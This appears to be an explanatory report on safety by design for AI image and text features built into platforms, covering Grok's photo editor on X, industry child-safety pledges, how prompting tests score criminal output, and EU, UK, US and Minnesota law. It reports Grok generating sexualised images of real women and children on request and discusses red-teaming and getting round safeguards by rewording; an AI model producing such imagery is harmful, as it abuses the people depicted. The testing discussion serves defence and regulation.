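# Safety by design for generative AI features: testing whether a platform's built-in tools can be prompted to produce criminal content

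## AI features inside platforms and the idea of safety by design

A built-in AI feature is a generative AI tool inside a platform that people use for something else, such as a social network, messaging app, photo library or search engine. It can write text or make and edit images, audio or video on request. Most requests are harmless, but some ask for criminal output, which is content that is illegal to make, possess or share in the relevant jurisdiction. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the most serious example, and in many countries the term covers material that is wholly or partly AI-generated. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) consists of intimate or sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent, whether with a camera or with AI. Fraud scripts, cloned voices and help with planning violence can also be criminal output.

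Safety by design means assessing and reducing foreseeable harm during a product's design, before its release, instead of mainly removing harm afterwards. For an AI feature, the practical questions are whether a user can prompt it to produce criminal output and whether the company found this out before the public did. Finding out requires tests, such as a prompting test, in which testers send requests to a feature and record what it returns. The failure rate is the share of forbidden requests that produced forbidden output. Red-teaming is the wider practice of trying, with permission, to make a system do what it should not. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, blocks, detects or corrects forbidden output.

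### What changes when the tool is inside the platform

Several large companies now offer AI features inside their platforms. In September 2025, Google added "conversational editing" to Google Photos, which lets users type a change for its Gemini model to make. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* compares this with an April 2026 update that added typed AI edits to the photo editor on X (formerly Twitter). Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Search engines added generative AI earlier. In 2023, *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, listed Microsoft's Bing among popular services with generative AI.

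X's image editor runs on Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI introduced in 2023. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) dates Grok's integration into X to December 2024. When a user calls on Grok in a public thread, it replies publicly in the same thread. Image editing arrived in late December 2025. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), a user could hover over any picture on X, click an "Edit Image" icon and type the change into a text box, and the person in the picture received no notice. Complaints about sexualised images of women and children followed within days.

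A surface is any place where people can reach the same feature. Grok's surfaces include its public replies, the photo editor, and its own app and website. Safeguards can differ from one surface to another. Brazilian authorities seem to have had this in mind when they ordered X to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of children and of non-consenting adults. According to an article published by Chambers, the order covers all versions, plans and modalities of the tool. The model and the platform may also come from different companies. EU law calls a company a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal non-professional activity.

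A stand-alone chatbot does not give its user direct access to an audience. An update covered in Bloomberg's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Updated to Make Images Better and Faster* (2025) gave ChatGPT a separate section for making images, but users still have to go to that section, upload any photograph they want to use, and publish the result elsewhere.

Dedicated nudification apps differ from built-in features mainly in purpose. They exist to sell nudification, the use of AI to alter a photograph of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed. The Tech Transparency Project, cited by Chambers, found at least 102 apps in the Google and Apple stores that could undress women in photographs or leave them in underwear. A built-in feature has many ordinary uses. An analysis of 41,000 public exchanges with Grok, summarised by Fontana and colleagues, found that people mostly sought information, checked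 facts and argued. The objection to a nudification app is to the product itself, while the objection to a built-in feature is to particular outputs, so a great deal depends on which requests its safeguards stop. Built-in features also have a far larger audience. X has more than half a billion monthly users, according to the Geraldton Guardian's *Australia's eSafety Commissioner deeply concerned by sexual images created by Grok*.

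Fontana and colleagues describe four steps in the older way of making and sharing a sexualised image of a real person. The abuser first acquired a capable tool, typically a nudification app or website or a specially adapted model, then found and uploaded photographs of the target. The tool generated the image in private, and the abuser then distributed it through a public channel. Each step posed some difficulty. Acquiring the tool took some technical effort, distributing the image required somewhere to host it, and there was a gap between making the image and sharing it.

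A tool that posts its answers publicly combines these steps. The tool is already in the platform, the photograph is either there too or attached to the request, and the generated image is itself a public post. The older process also let several parties intervene, since an app store could remove the tool and a hosting site could refuse the picture. When a feature generates and publishes an image in one step, its own safeguards are the last check before the image reaches an audience. This applies in full only to features that publish automatically. Someone who makes an image in a private chat still has to post it, though on a social network that may take a few seconds.

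In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Katia Potapov of the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, argues that generative AI changes a platform's responsibility. Earlier platforms distributed content, but generative ones create it, which makes the platform "part of the production process". Potapov adds that risks compound as a product gains abilities. For example, adding voice cloning to a tool that already writes text makes impersonation possible in a way that neither ability did alone. A safety review from the original launch therefore gives little information about the risks of a feature that the company adds two years later.

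### The Australian principles

The idea of addressing such risks in advance predates generative AI. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began work on safety by design in 2018 and set out three principles in *Safety by Design* (2019). In a talk published with eSafety's *Safety by Design* web guidance, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compares the principles with the campaign for seatbelts. She says drivers now take built-in protection for granted, while the online world "was built for speed".

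Under the first principle, service provider responsibility, the burden of safety should never fall on the user alone. Companies should make named people or teams accountable for user safety, write risk and impact assessments, and have processes to prevent harm by catching illegal content. Under the second principle, user empowerment and autonomy, safety tools should start at their most protective settings. The step most relevant to AI features also falls under this principle. Companies should evaluate every design and function, and mitigate the risks to all users, before public release. An edit button that works on anybody's photograph without telling the person in it is hard to reconcile with either requirement. Under the third principle, transparency and accountability, companies should publish yearly figures on reported abuse and on how well their moderation works.

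eSafety offered all of this as guidance, a template for companies of any size. Inman Grant concedes in the same talk that "principles themselves do not lead to tangible change", and eSafety went on to build self-assessment tools in which a company answers questions about its leadership, internal policies and moderation and receives a tailored report. These tools examine how a company organises its work, but they do not test how its products respond to requests. The regulator's 2023 position statement on generative AI came closer to such testing, since eSafety lists red-teaming before deployment, routine stress tests with diverse teams and third-party audits among its recommended measures.

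### The 2024 pledge on generative AI and child safety

In April 2024 two American organisations, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, adapted safety by design to AI models. Thorn is a nonprofit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human works on responsible technology more broadly. Their paper, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), covers the whole life of a model, with principles grouped under development, deployment and maintenance.

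During development, companies are to keep CSAM out of training data, stress-test their models and build in provenance signals that mark images as AI-generated. Testing is still necessary when the data is clean because a model can combine things it learned separately, which researchers call compositional generalisation. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may therefore be able to produce abusive images even if its training data contained none. At deployment, companies are to assess models before hosting them, combat abusive content throughout their systems, let users report problems and publish safety information about each model. During maintenance, which follows release, they are to remove nudification services and abusive models from platforms and search results, fight CSAM on the platform, and invest in research as methods of misuse change.

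The paper addresses social platforms and search engines as well as AI developers. It uses "AI provider" for an organisation that hosts models, whereas in EU law the provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The paper's scope is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers sexual harm to children and only encourages readers to consider how the measures might apply to terrorism, disinformation or intimate images of adults. A platform could offer a feature that undresses adults in images on request without breaching any of these commitments.

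Thorn (2024) named nine companies as signatories on 23 April 2024: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024), the co-organiser's announcement, also included Amazon. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined later that year. Thorn (2025) lists eleven signatories, and neither xAI nor X is among them, so the company with the best-known public image tool on a social network had made none of these promises.

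The signatories committed to "structured, scalable and consistent" stress-testing throughout development to check whether their models can produce CSAM or other material that sexually exploits children, and to feeding the findings back into training. They added that testing must stay "within the bounds of law". In some countries, making such an image is a crime even for a tester.

Signatories also promised to report on progress. The early updates were thin. In October 2024 both Civitai, which hosts other people's models, and Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, told Thorn that they had made no additional progress since July because of other priorities. The first annual report, by Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, covers April 2024 to April 2025 and shows how differently the companies understood the same sentence about testing:

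| Company | What it reported about stress-testing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested all its generative models, with internal and outside experts; it released no model with image, video or audio output in the period |
| Google | Wrote over 19,000 adversarial prompts and evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024 |
| Meta | Red-teams and evaluates its models, but says US federal law limits what it can test |
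| OpenAI | Uses several layers of testing across text, image, audio and video models; gave no figures |
| Mistral AI | Runs automated evaluations of its text and multimodal models; planned more red-teaming in 2025 |
| Metaphysic | Had no consistent red-teaming yet; carried out two dry runs |
| Civitai, Invoke | Said they had no models of their own to test |

Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI met the reporting commitment by pointing to transparency reports of their own. Thorn audited none of this information.

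The table contains no failure rate. Google's 700,000 is the number of responses it examined, and the figure does not show how many were bad. Anthropic's 100 per cent is the share of models tested. These numbers are evidence of effort, considerable in Google's case, but they do not show whether any product is safe.

The answers from Civitai and Invoke point to a gap in safety by design for built-in features, because a platform that installs another company's model could read the promise to stress-test models as that company's responsibility. Portnoff and Simpson found no shortfall in either company's development-stage testing because neither develops models, but both offer models to users. The deployment principles are meant to cover that situation, and Thorn found that Civitai fell short of them because, in January 2025, it had not yet started assessing new models before hosting them. Mistral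 AI similarly gets its image generation from another company, Black Forest Labs.

Thorn's own summary of the year, *Safety by Design* (2025), is more upbeat. It credits the companies with blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removing hundreds of abusive models. But the number of blocked attempts is an imperfect measure of success, because it rises with demand as well as with better detection, and it excludes the attempts that got through. Thorn also says that outside assessments reveal problems that internal teams miss, and calls for public-private partnerships so that such testing can be done lawfully.

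### Why a promise to test is not yet a standard

Thorn distinguishes red-teaming, which looks for any flaws and weaknesses, from safety assessment, which evaluates whether a model has passed predetermined criteria. A safety assessment ends in a pass or a fail, but a red team that finds nothing may have missed flaws through bad luck or lack of imagination.

Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* gives the text of the pledge at length. The pledge sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of requests, and it does not require anyone outside the company to take part in testing. It commits the company to mitigate any issues it finds before hosting a model, but does not specify how far the company must reduce them. Thorn's recommendations on red-teaming are similar. After each round, the new version of a model should be "less able" to produce the forbidden content from the same request. The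 company decides how often to test, whether to use known or new prompts, and whether to hire outsiders.

Suppose two companies each send 10,000 forbidden requests to their own image editor. The first company gets forbidden output 10 times and the second 1,000 times. Both retrain their models, halve the number of failures, and release the product. Both have kept their word, because they tested their models and used the findings to make them less able to do harm, but the second product still fails a hundred times as often as the first.

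Testing needs a threshold that someone sets before seeing the results, even though there are reasons for leaving the promise open. The law prevents companies from running the most direct test for CSAM, and what they may do instead varies by country. A fixed list of test requests also becomes outdated, and a developer can train a model to refuse exactly those requests while close variants still work. These are good reasons to keep red-teaming alongside a fixed test.

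Another difficulty is deciding what to test. The signatories promised to test models, and Thorn marks its red-teaming recommendation as relevant to AI developers. But people on a social network use a feature, which combines a model with filters, settings, other people's photographs and an interface that may publish the result immediately. A model that behaves acceptably in a developer's laboratory can behave badly when it is built into a platform's editing tool. A standard for built-in features would therefore have to specify which interfaces and account types it covers, and which later changes require a new test.

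Thorn led the formation of a working group at IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards, to turn the 2024 principles into a formal document. According to Thorn, the group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. IEEE describes the document, P3462, as recommendations for developing, deploying and maintaining generative models. As a recommended practice, it would not by itself require any company to meet a pass mark. In August 2026, IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still listed it without a publication year.

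## Deciding which outputs are criminal

A court applying a criminal statute can hear evidence about what a person knew and intended, but a tester has only the request and the picture or text that came back. To score an output, the tester has to break each offence down into facts that two people looking at the same output would record in the same way. For an intimate image of an adult, the main facts are whether the person is real and identifiable, whether the image is realistic, which parts of the body it shows, what covers them, and whether it shows sexual activity. The tester assesses apparent age first, because stricter law applies to images of anyone who appears to be a child.

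An output does not show whether the person depicted consented. The person in a test photograph has normally agreed to take part, so testers record what the request indicated about consent and classify the result as if the person had not agreed. They should also keep the recorded facts alongside the final label, because the law can change, and a tester who had kept only the labels would then have to look at every image again. For example, Minnesota's statute on nudification took effect in August 2026, and a court suspended it in October.

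### Making, possessing, sharing and assisting

Each offence covers particular acts, such as making, sharing or possessing an image, and a feature may be involved in only some of them. A public reply from Grok that contains an image involves both making and sharing it, while a private chat may involve only making the image and, if the user saves it, possession. A feature that writes a convincing message from a fake bank assists a fraud, but someone else still has to commit it. In England and Wales, asking for an intimate image of an adult to be made without that person's consent is also an offence, even if no image results.

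Software has no intent, so testers have to score each output conditionally, by asking whether a user would commit a crime by making, keeping or sharing it without consent and with the state of mind the offence requires. The answer can differ for each act, so the score sheet needs a column for each. Whether the company is also liable is a separate question.

### Sexual images of children

The three jurisdictions largely agree on AI-generated CSAM. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise producing, possessing and distributing such material, including realistic images, but lets them exempt some realistic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs however they were made. A 2009 statute makes it an offence to possess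 drawings and other non-photographic images of this kind.

US federal child pornography law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, and images altered to show an identifiable minor in such conduct. The law is less settled for images of children who do not exist. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on virtual child pornography, and Congress replaced it with narrower wording and a separate offence for obscene depictions. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. California law has expressly covered AI-generated material since January 2025.

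These differences matter more to a defence lawyer than to a tester, who should put any sexualised image of an apparent child in the criminal category. The English offence depends on whether the image is indecent, and an image of a clothed child can be indecent. A scale based on how much clothing an image shows is therefore suitable only for images of adults.

### Intimate images of adults

The jurisdictions differ most on whether it is a crime to make an intimate image of an adult without their consent. England and Wales have criminalised this, while US federal law and the EU's criminal directive apply only once the image is published.

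| | Making a realistic nude image of an adult without consent | Sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No EU-wide crime of making alone; national law varies | A 2024 directive requires states to criminalise publishing manipulated images of apparent sexual activity that are likely to cause serious harm, by June 2027 |
| England and Wales | A crime since February 2026, as is requesting it | A crime since January 2024 |
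| US federal law | No general crime | A crime since May 2025, subject to conditions on harm and public interest |
| Minnesota | Civil ban on the tool, suspended since October 2026 | A crime since 2023 |

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the English offence of creating an intimate image. It applies to the person who makes or requests the image, but someone who reasonably believes the subject consented does not commit it. In December 2025, the UK government announced a separate ban on nudification tools, aimed at whoever makes or supplies them. It chose to legislate through the Crime and Policing Bill, which also contained an offence of possessing AI tools optimised to produce CSAM. Provisions of a UK Act often take effect months after it passes, so testers need the commencement date of the relevant section as well as the date of the Act.

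The US federal offence, under the Take It Down Act, covers publishing or threatening to publish an intimate image, including AI-generated images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. California's 2024 offence also requires distribution. Minnesota's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370* made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. *SF 5271*, a Minnesota bill introduced in May 2026, would have made nudifying an image a crime in itself.

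### What counts as intimate in EU law

The EU has the most detailed definition, which appears in product regulation rather than criminal law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. One concerns systems that generate CSAM, as the 2011 directive defines it. The other, on non-consensual intimate material, has four elements.

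The depiction must be realistic, which means that the person's face, voice or body must look or sound credibly lifelike. The setting can be absurd, and the body need not match the person's actual one. For example, a photorealistic nude of a politician on the moon would qualify, but a cartoon or a physically impossible body would not. The rule covers audio as well as images and video.

The person must be identifiable. A realistic nude of nobody in particular falls outside the prohibition.

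The material must show the person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The article does not list the intimate parts, but a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the operative text) lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The word "notably" comes before the list, so it may not be exhaustive. The prohibition does not cover realistic partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts and no sexually explicit activity.

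Finally, the person must not have given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular generation or alteration. Someone who posts a holiday photograph has not, by doing so, consented to an edit of it. With valid consent, a virtual fitting room or a medical simulation may show intimate parts.

If a picture is already intimate, changing its background or contrast does not count as manipulation, but increasing the exposure of an intimate part or altering the nature of a sexual act does. The tester therefore has to compare the result with the original.

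Matching this definition does not by itself make an output criminal or put the company in breach. For a system not intended to make such material, the prohibition on the provider also depends on whether the result was foreseeable and reproducible and whether reasonable safeguards were missing. The prohibition on use applies only to deployers, so it does not cover someone who uses a system to undress a colleague in a photograph for private purposes. The European Union regulation leaves open prosecuting that person under national criminal law.

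### Minnesota's wider definition

Minnesota's legislature targeted the tool that makes the images because making it an offence to share them helps little until one circulates. At a House committee hearing in February 2026, three women testified that a man they had trusted had nudified photographs of them and of dozens of others. One, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account.

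Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images or doing it for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image so that it depicts an intimate part "not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable individual. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual. The civil penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times the actual damages. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), the penalty falls on the platform, not the individual user. The statute exempts tools that require substantial technological or artistic skill from the user, so it probably covers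 an edit box that takes a typed sentence but not conventional photo-editing software.

House File 1606 and the EU rule both require realism and an identifiable person, but they differ in the body parts they cover. House File 1606 borrows its list from the state's sexual offences statute, which appears in Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) and covers "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". That list helps to define unlawful touching, where including the inner thigh makes sense. In a rule about pictures, it covers parts of the body that ordinary clothing often exposes. The Senate companion bill, as first introduced, referred instead to the definition in the 2023 deepfake law, which is limited to the genitals, pubic area, anus and female nipple.

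The other large difference is that House File 1606 does not mention consent. An adult who asks for a picture of himself in running shorts may get an image showing part of his inner thigh that the original photo did not show, and his consent makes no difference under the statute's wording.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the company called the statute an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Overbreadth is a doctrine of American free-speech law under which a litigant can attack a whole statute if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate scope. The label "content-based" matters because courts apply their most demanding test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech for what it communicates.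 xAI did not dispute that the state may act against fake nudes of real people made without consent. Its complaint was about everything else the statute catches, and the shorts example shows that the wording gives this argument some material.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued first that xAI could not speak for its users because their interests conflict. xAI says it forbids users to nudify real people, and it has sued some of them for doing so. The office also argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, is a tool with which other people make content. Using a comparison from an earlier copyright case, the brief says that selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops is not a form of reading.

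The state then argued that the law regulates what a tool can do, regardless of the ideas its pictures express, and so needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The state added that even if the law restricts some protected speech, xAI had not shown that its unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones, which include applications to child pornography, obscenity and "revenge porn".

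The claim of content neutrality seems the weaker part of this reply. Nobody can tell whether a tool breaks the law without looking at what its images show, and the brief itself introduces the statute as one that bans "AI-generated sexual images". The argument about proportion is harder for xAI to answer, but much depends on how a court reads the word "depict". The law covers an enormous number of innocent pictures if a groin under trousers counts as depicted, but far fewer if the part must be bare or nearly so. A court can adopt the narrower reading, and the state reminded the judge that courts must consider any limiting interpretation that an enforcement agency proposes. The missing consent element is harder to fix by interpretation.

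No ruling up to the appeals court's order of 2 October settles any of this. In his *Order* (2026) of 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused emergency relief because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, finding that the delay strongly suggested a lack of irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The case tracker AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later.

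xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it would be a mistake to read it as a finding that the law is overbroad.

EU legislators evidently considered a similar objection. Their regulation defends its interference with free expression as "closely tailored", citing limits that include an exemption for consent and a restriction to cases where the system increases nudity or explicitness. Minnesota's law has no consent exemption, and its list of body parts goes well beyond nudity.

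### One photograph, three edits

Suppose a tester starts with a photograph of an identifiable adult in a coat and long trousers. The tester makes three requests, for images of the same person in swimwear, in transparent clothing and with no clothing. Each result is photorealistic and shows no sexual activity, and the scorer assumes the person did not consent.

| Law | Swimwear | Transparent clothing | Nudity |
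|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act definition | Outside, unless the cut exposes a listed part | Probably inside if a listed part is visible | Inside |
| England and Wales, creating or sharing | Probably outside | Inside if genitals, buttocks or breasts are visible | Inside |
| US federal law, publishing | Outside | Uncertain | Inside, if the other conditions are met |
| Minnesota House File 1606 (suspended) | Inside if it shows, for example, the inner thigh | Inside if a listed part is visible | Inside |

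All four laws cover the nude image, but for different acts. A user who made it in a private chat and never shared it would commit an offence in England but not under the federal statute. A nude pose without sexual activity may fall outside the minimum that the EU's 2024 directive requires states to criminalise, although the AI Act clearly covers it.

The laws treat transparent clothing differently because they define exposure differently. The English statute expressly treats parts visible through wet or transparent clothing as exposed. It does the same for parts covered only by underwear, so it applies to an edit that puts someone in lingerie but probably not to one that puts them in a similar-looking bikini. The federal definition refers to "uncovered" parts, and a court could reasonably decide either way about sheer fabric. The test in the EU recital is whether intimate parts are "revealed",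 which suggests that visibility matters more than the presence of cloth.

The swimwear edit is the most likely to produce a misleading headline. It can humiliate the person shown, and a user may have requested it for that reason. But the EU rule doesn't cover it if no intimate part shows, and only Minnesota's law clearly does. Even under Minnesota's law, the result depends on the original photograph. If the person was wearing shorts in it, the inner thigh might already have been visible, and the edit would need to reveal another listed part.

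### Text, where intent decides

Text alone seldom shows whether it is criminal. The same fake bank message can be used in a fraud or in a staff training course. In England, making or supplying an article for use in fraud, including an electronic file, is an offence if the person knows or intends that use. Whether a threat is criminal also depends partly on the speaker's state of mind. In the United States, a prosecutor must show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence.

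The jurisdictions differ more over incitement and instructions. American law protects advocacy of violence unless it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Explaining how to make a bomb is a federal crime if the person intends the information to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. In the UK, collecting information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence without proof of a terrorist purpose, though a reasonable excuse is a defence.

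A tester can deal with this by including the context in the request. If the tester writes that the recipients are real customers whom the sender means to deceive, and the feature returns a usable message, the output would assist fraud. If the tester gives no purpose, the same text does not justify a criminal label. The score sheet should record whether the feature refused separately from whether its output was useful, because a feature may agree to help and then offer only generalities that assist nobody.

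### A scale with three labels

Once the facts are on record, each forbidden output gets one of three labels:

- Criminal: making, possessing or sharing the output, or supplying it to assist a crime, would be an offence in a named jurisdiction on the date of the test. The tester records which act and which offence.
- Against the platform's rules: no offence applies, but the company's published policy on that date forbids the output.
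- Harmful but lawful: neither the law nor the policy forbids it, but it meets a definition of harm that the tester wrote down before starting.

An output that is both criminal and against policy counts once, as criminal, with the policy breach noted beside it. Where the law is unclear, as with transparent clothing under the federal statute, the tester should mark the result as unresolved and report the total with and without it. A separate yes-or-no field, not the criminal label, records whether the output matches a product rule such as the EU definition or House File 1606, because neither rule makes the user's conduct a crime.

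In England, the swimwear edit would probably be harmful but lawful on a platform with no policy about it, but it would break the rules of a platform that forbids putting real people into revealing clothing without their consent. A company can therefore lower its count of rule violations by relaxing its policy, and comparing two platforms on that count alone would favour the one with fewer rules. The count of criminal outputs does not have this defect, provided the tester applies the same jurisdiction's law to both platforms.

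Suppose testers send 200 forbidden requests and get 10 criminal outputs, 30 that only break the platform's rules and 60 that are harmful but lawful. The overall failure rate is 50 per cent, but the rate for criminal output is 5 per cent. A report that gives only the 50 per cent figure under a headline about criminal content overstates the finding tenfold.

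## What the law requires of the provider

A user who requests an intimate image of someone without their consent may commit an offence. The company whose feature made the image is rarely guilty of the same offence, because it lacked the user's intent. Lawmakers instead impose separate duties on companies that concern how they design their products. The European Union bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual abuse imagery and lack safeguards, and it requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. The United Kingdom requires risk assessments and safety measures from services where users share content. US federal law mostly applies after someone has published an image.

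A test result can therefore be important evidence under one law and irrelevant under another, depending on who offers the feature and where on the platform it failed.

### The EU prohibition, element by element

The European Union added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. They forbid placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that generates CSAM or non-consensual intimate material. That wording alone would cover almost every capable image generator, but a further paragraph limits the ban on providers to two cases.

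One is a system whose intended purpose is to generate such material. This category includes nudification apps. A company may still sell a tool for making intimate images of consenting adults, but under recital 12 of the amending regulation, it should build in a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The CSAM prohibition has no consent exception.

A built-in feature with many ordinary uses can only fall under the other case, and then only if several conditions are met together.

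The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions must make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Since the complaints about Grok in January 2026, no company that lets users edit other people's photographs can plausibly claim that requests to undress the people in them are unforeseeable. Reproducibility is harder to define because the regulation sets no numerical threshold. If a request succeeds once in twenty attempts, a single success looks like an accident, but a user who tries twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden image, assuming the attempts are independent. Reading "reproducible" to mean every time or nearly every time, as a provider might argue, would defeat the ban's purpose, because a feature could then give forbidden images to any patient user and stay outside the ban.

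The outcome must be available **without significant technical modification**. The regulation does not define the phrase, but retraining a downloaded model on pornography would presumably qualify, and rewording a request would not. This condition protects companies that release open models, which other people can alter. It does little for the provider of a built-in feature, whose users can type requests but cannot alter the model.

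The ban applies only if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent the output, taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. A provider that launches with a good filter but has no way to act on complaints would meet only half of the requirement.

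The regulation expressly allows companies to develop models that are technically able to produce such images. A model that can draw a nude is lawful, but the provider must stop the feature from generating nude images of real people without their consent. The CSAM prohibition also allows some red-teaming, within the limits of national law.

Because the prohibition applies to systems rather than models, it partly closes the gap that the 2024 child-safety pledge left for platforms using other companies' models. A platform that markets a feature built on one of those models under its own name is the feature's provider, so the safeguards test applies to it directly.

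A platform that carries another company's assistant under that company's brand may be only a deployer. The ban covers a deployer only when it uses a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. It does not cover accidental generation, or lawful use of a system whose provider failed to install proper safeguards. A platform could apparently keep a badly protected third-party assistant in its menu without itself breaching Article 5, and any liability would have to come from the laws on platforms.

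Article 5's new wording concerns sexual material only. It has no counterpart for a feature that drafts fraud scripts or helps plan an attack.

### What counts as adequate

Recital 12 gives examples of suitable measures, none of them compulsory: cleaning the training data, refusal training, controls on prompts and outputs, content classifiers, usage restrictions, systems for detecting abuse, and channels for reporting material and having the company act on it. The measures should be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output in each specific case.

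A provider must satisfy both parts. If every large image editor were easy to misuse, a provider could match its competitors and still fail the second part, because its measures would not sufficiently reduce the risk. A provider whose feature accepts requests that rival products routinely refuse would have trouble with the first part, regardless of its own figures. Comparative prompting tests are therefore unusually relevant, because they show what other companies have managed to prevent.

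The word "demonstrably" also means that a company needs records of what it tested, when, and with what result. If it has installed filters but never measured them, it has little evidence to show.

The assessment takes account of known misuse and of circumvention that the provider could reasonably foresee, provided it requires no significant technical modification. A trick of wording that circulates on a public forum would probably count. When someone gets round a safeguard, the provider must take adequate corrective measures, as far as these are reasonable for the system and the way the company released it. The method of release matters because a company can change a feature on its own servers the same day but cannot recall every copy of a model whose files it has published. Recital 12 suggests that providers with control over the system, for instance through a platform or web interface,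 could also track and report misuse, subject to privacy law.

### Fines and enforcers

A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the higher limit applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore faces a maximum of €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces a maximum of €140,000. Companies just above the small-business threshold, which EU law calls small mid-caps, get the lower limit for some breaches of the Act but not for this one.

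Under a separate duty that took effect on the same day, providers of generative systems that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. The mark does not make a forbidden image lawful, but it may help others trace the image's origin.

National authorities and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforce the prohibitions. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reported, before the ban took effect, that only eight member states had designated a market surveillance authority. Regulators in Luxembourg could act under data protection law but had no power under the AI Act until parliament passed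 a national statute.

This matters less for features inside the biggest platforms, because the European Union gave the Commission the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. On smaller platforms, a victim may depend on whether the national authority is ready, unless the same corporate group develops both the model and the feature.

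### The Digital Services Act and the built-in chatbot

The Digital Services Act (DSA) was the EU's main law on the design of large platforms when Grok's image editing arrived. It places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) called the Grok episode a "crucial opportunity to test the effectiveness" of the existing rules.

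Article 34 of the DSA requires these companies to identify and assess systemic risks arising from the design, functioning or use of their services. These risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and harm to minors. The companies must do this at least once a year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing the design of a feature. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the company's expense.

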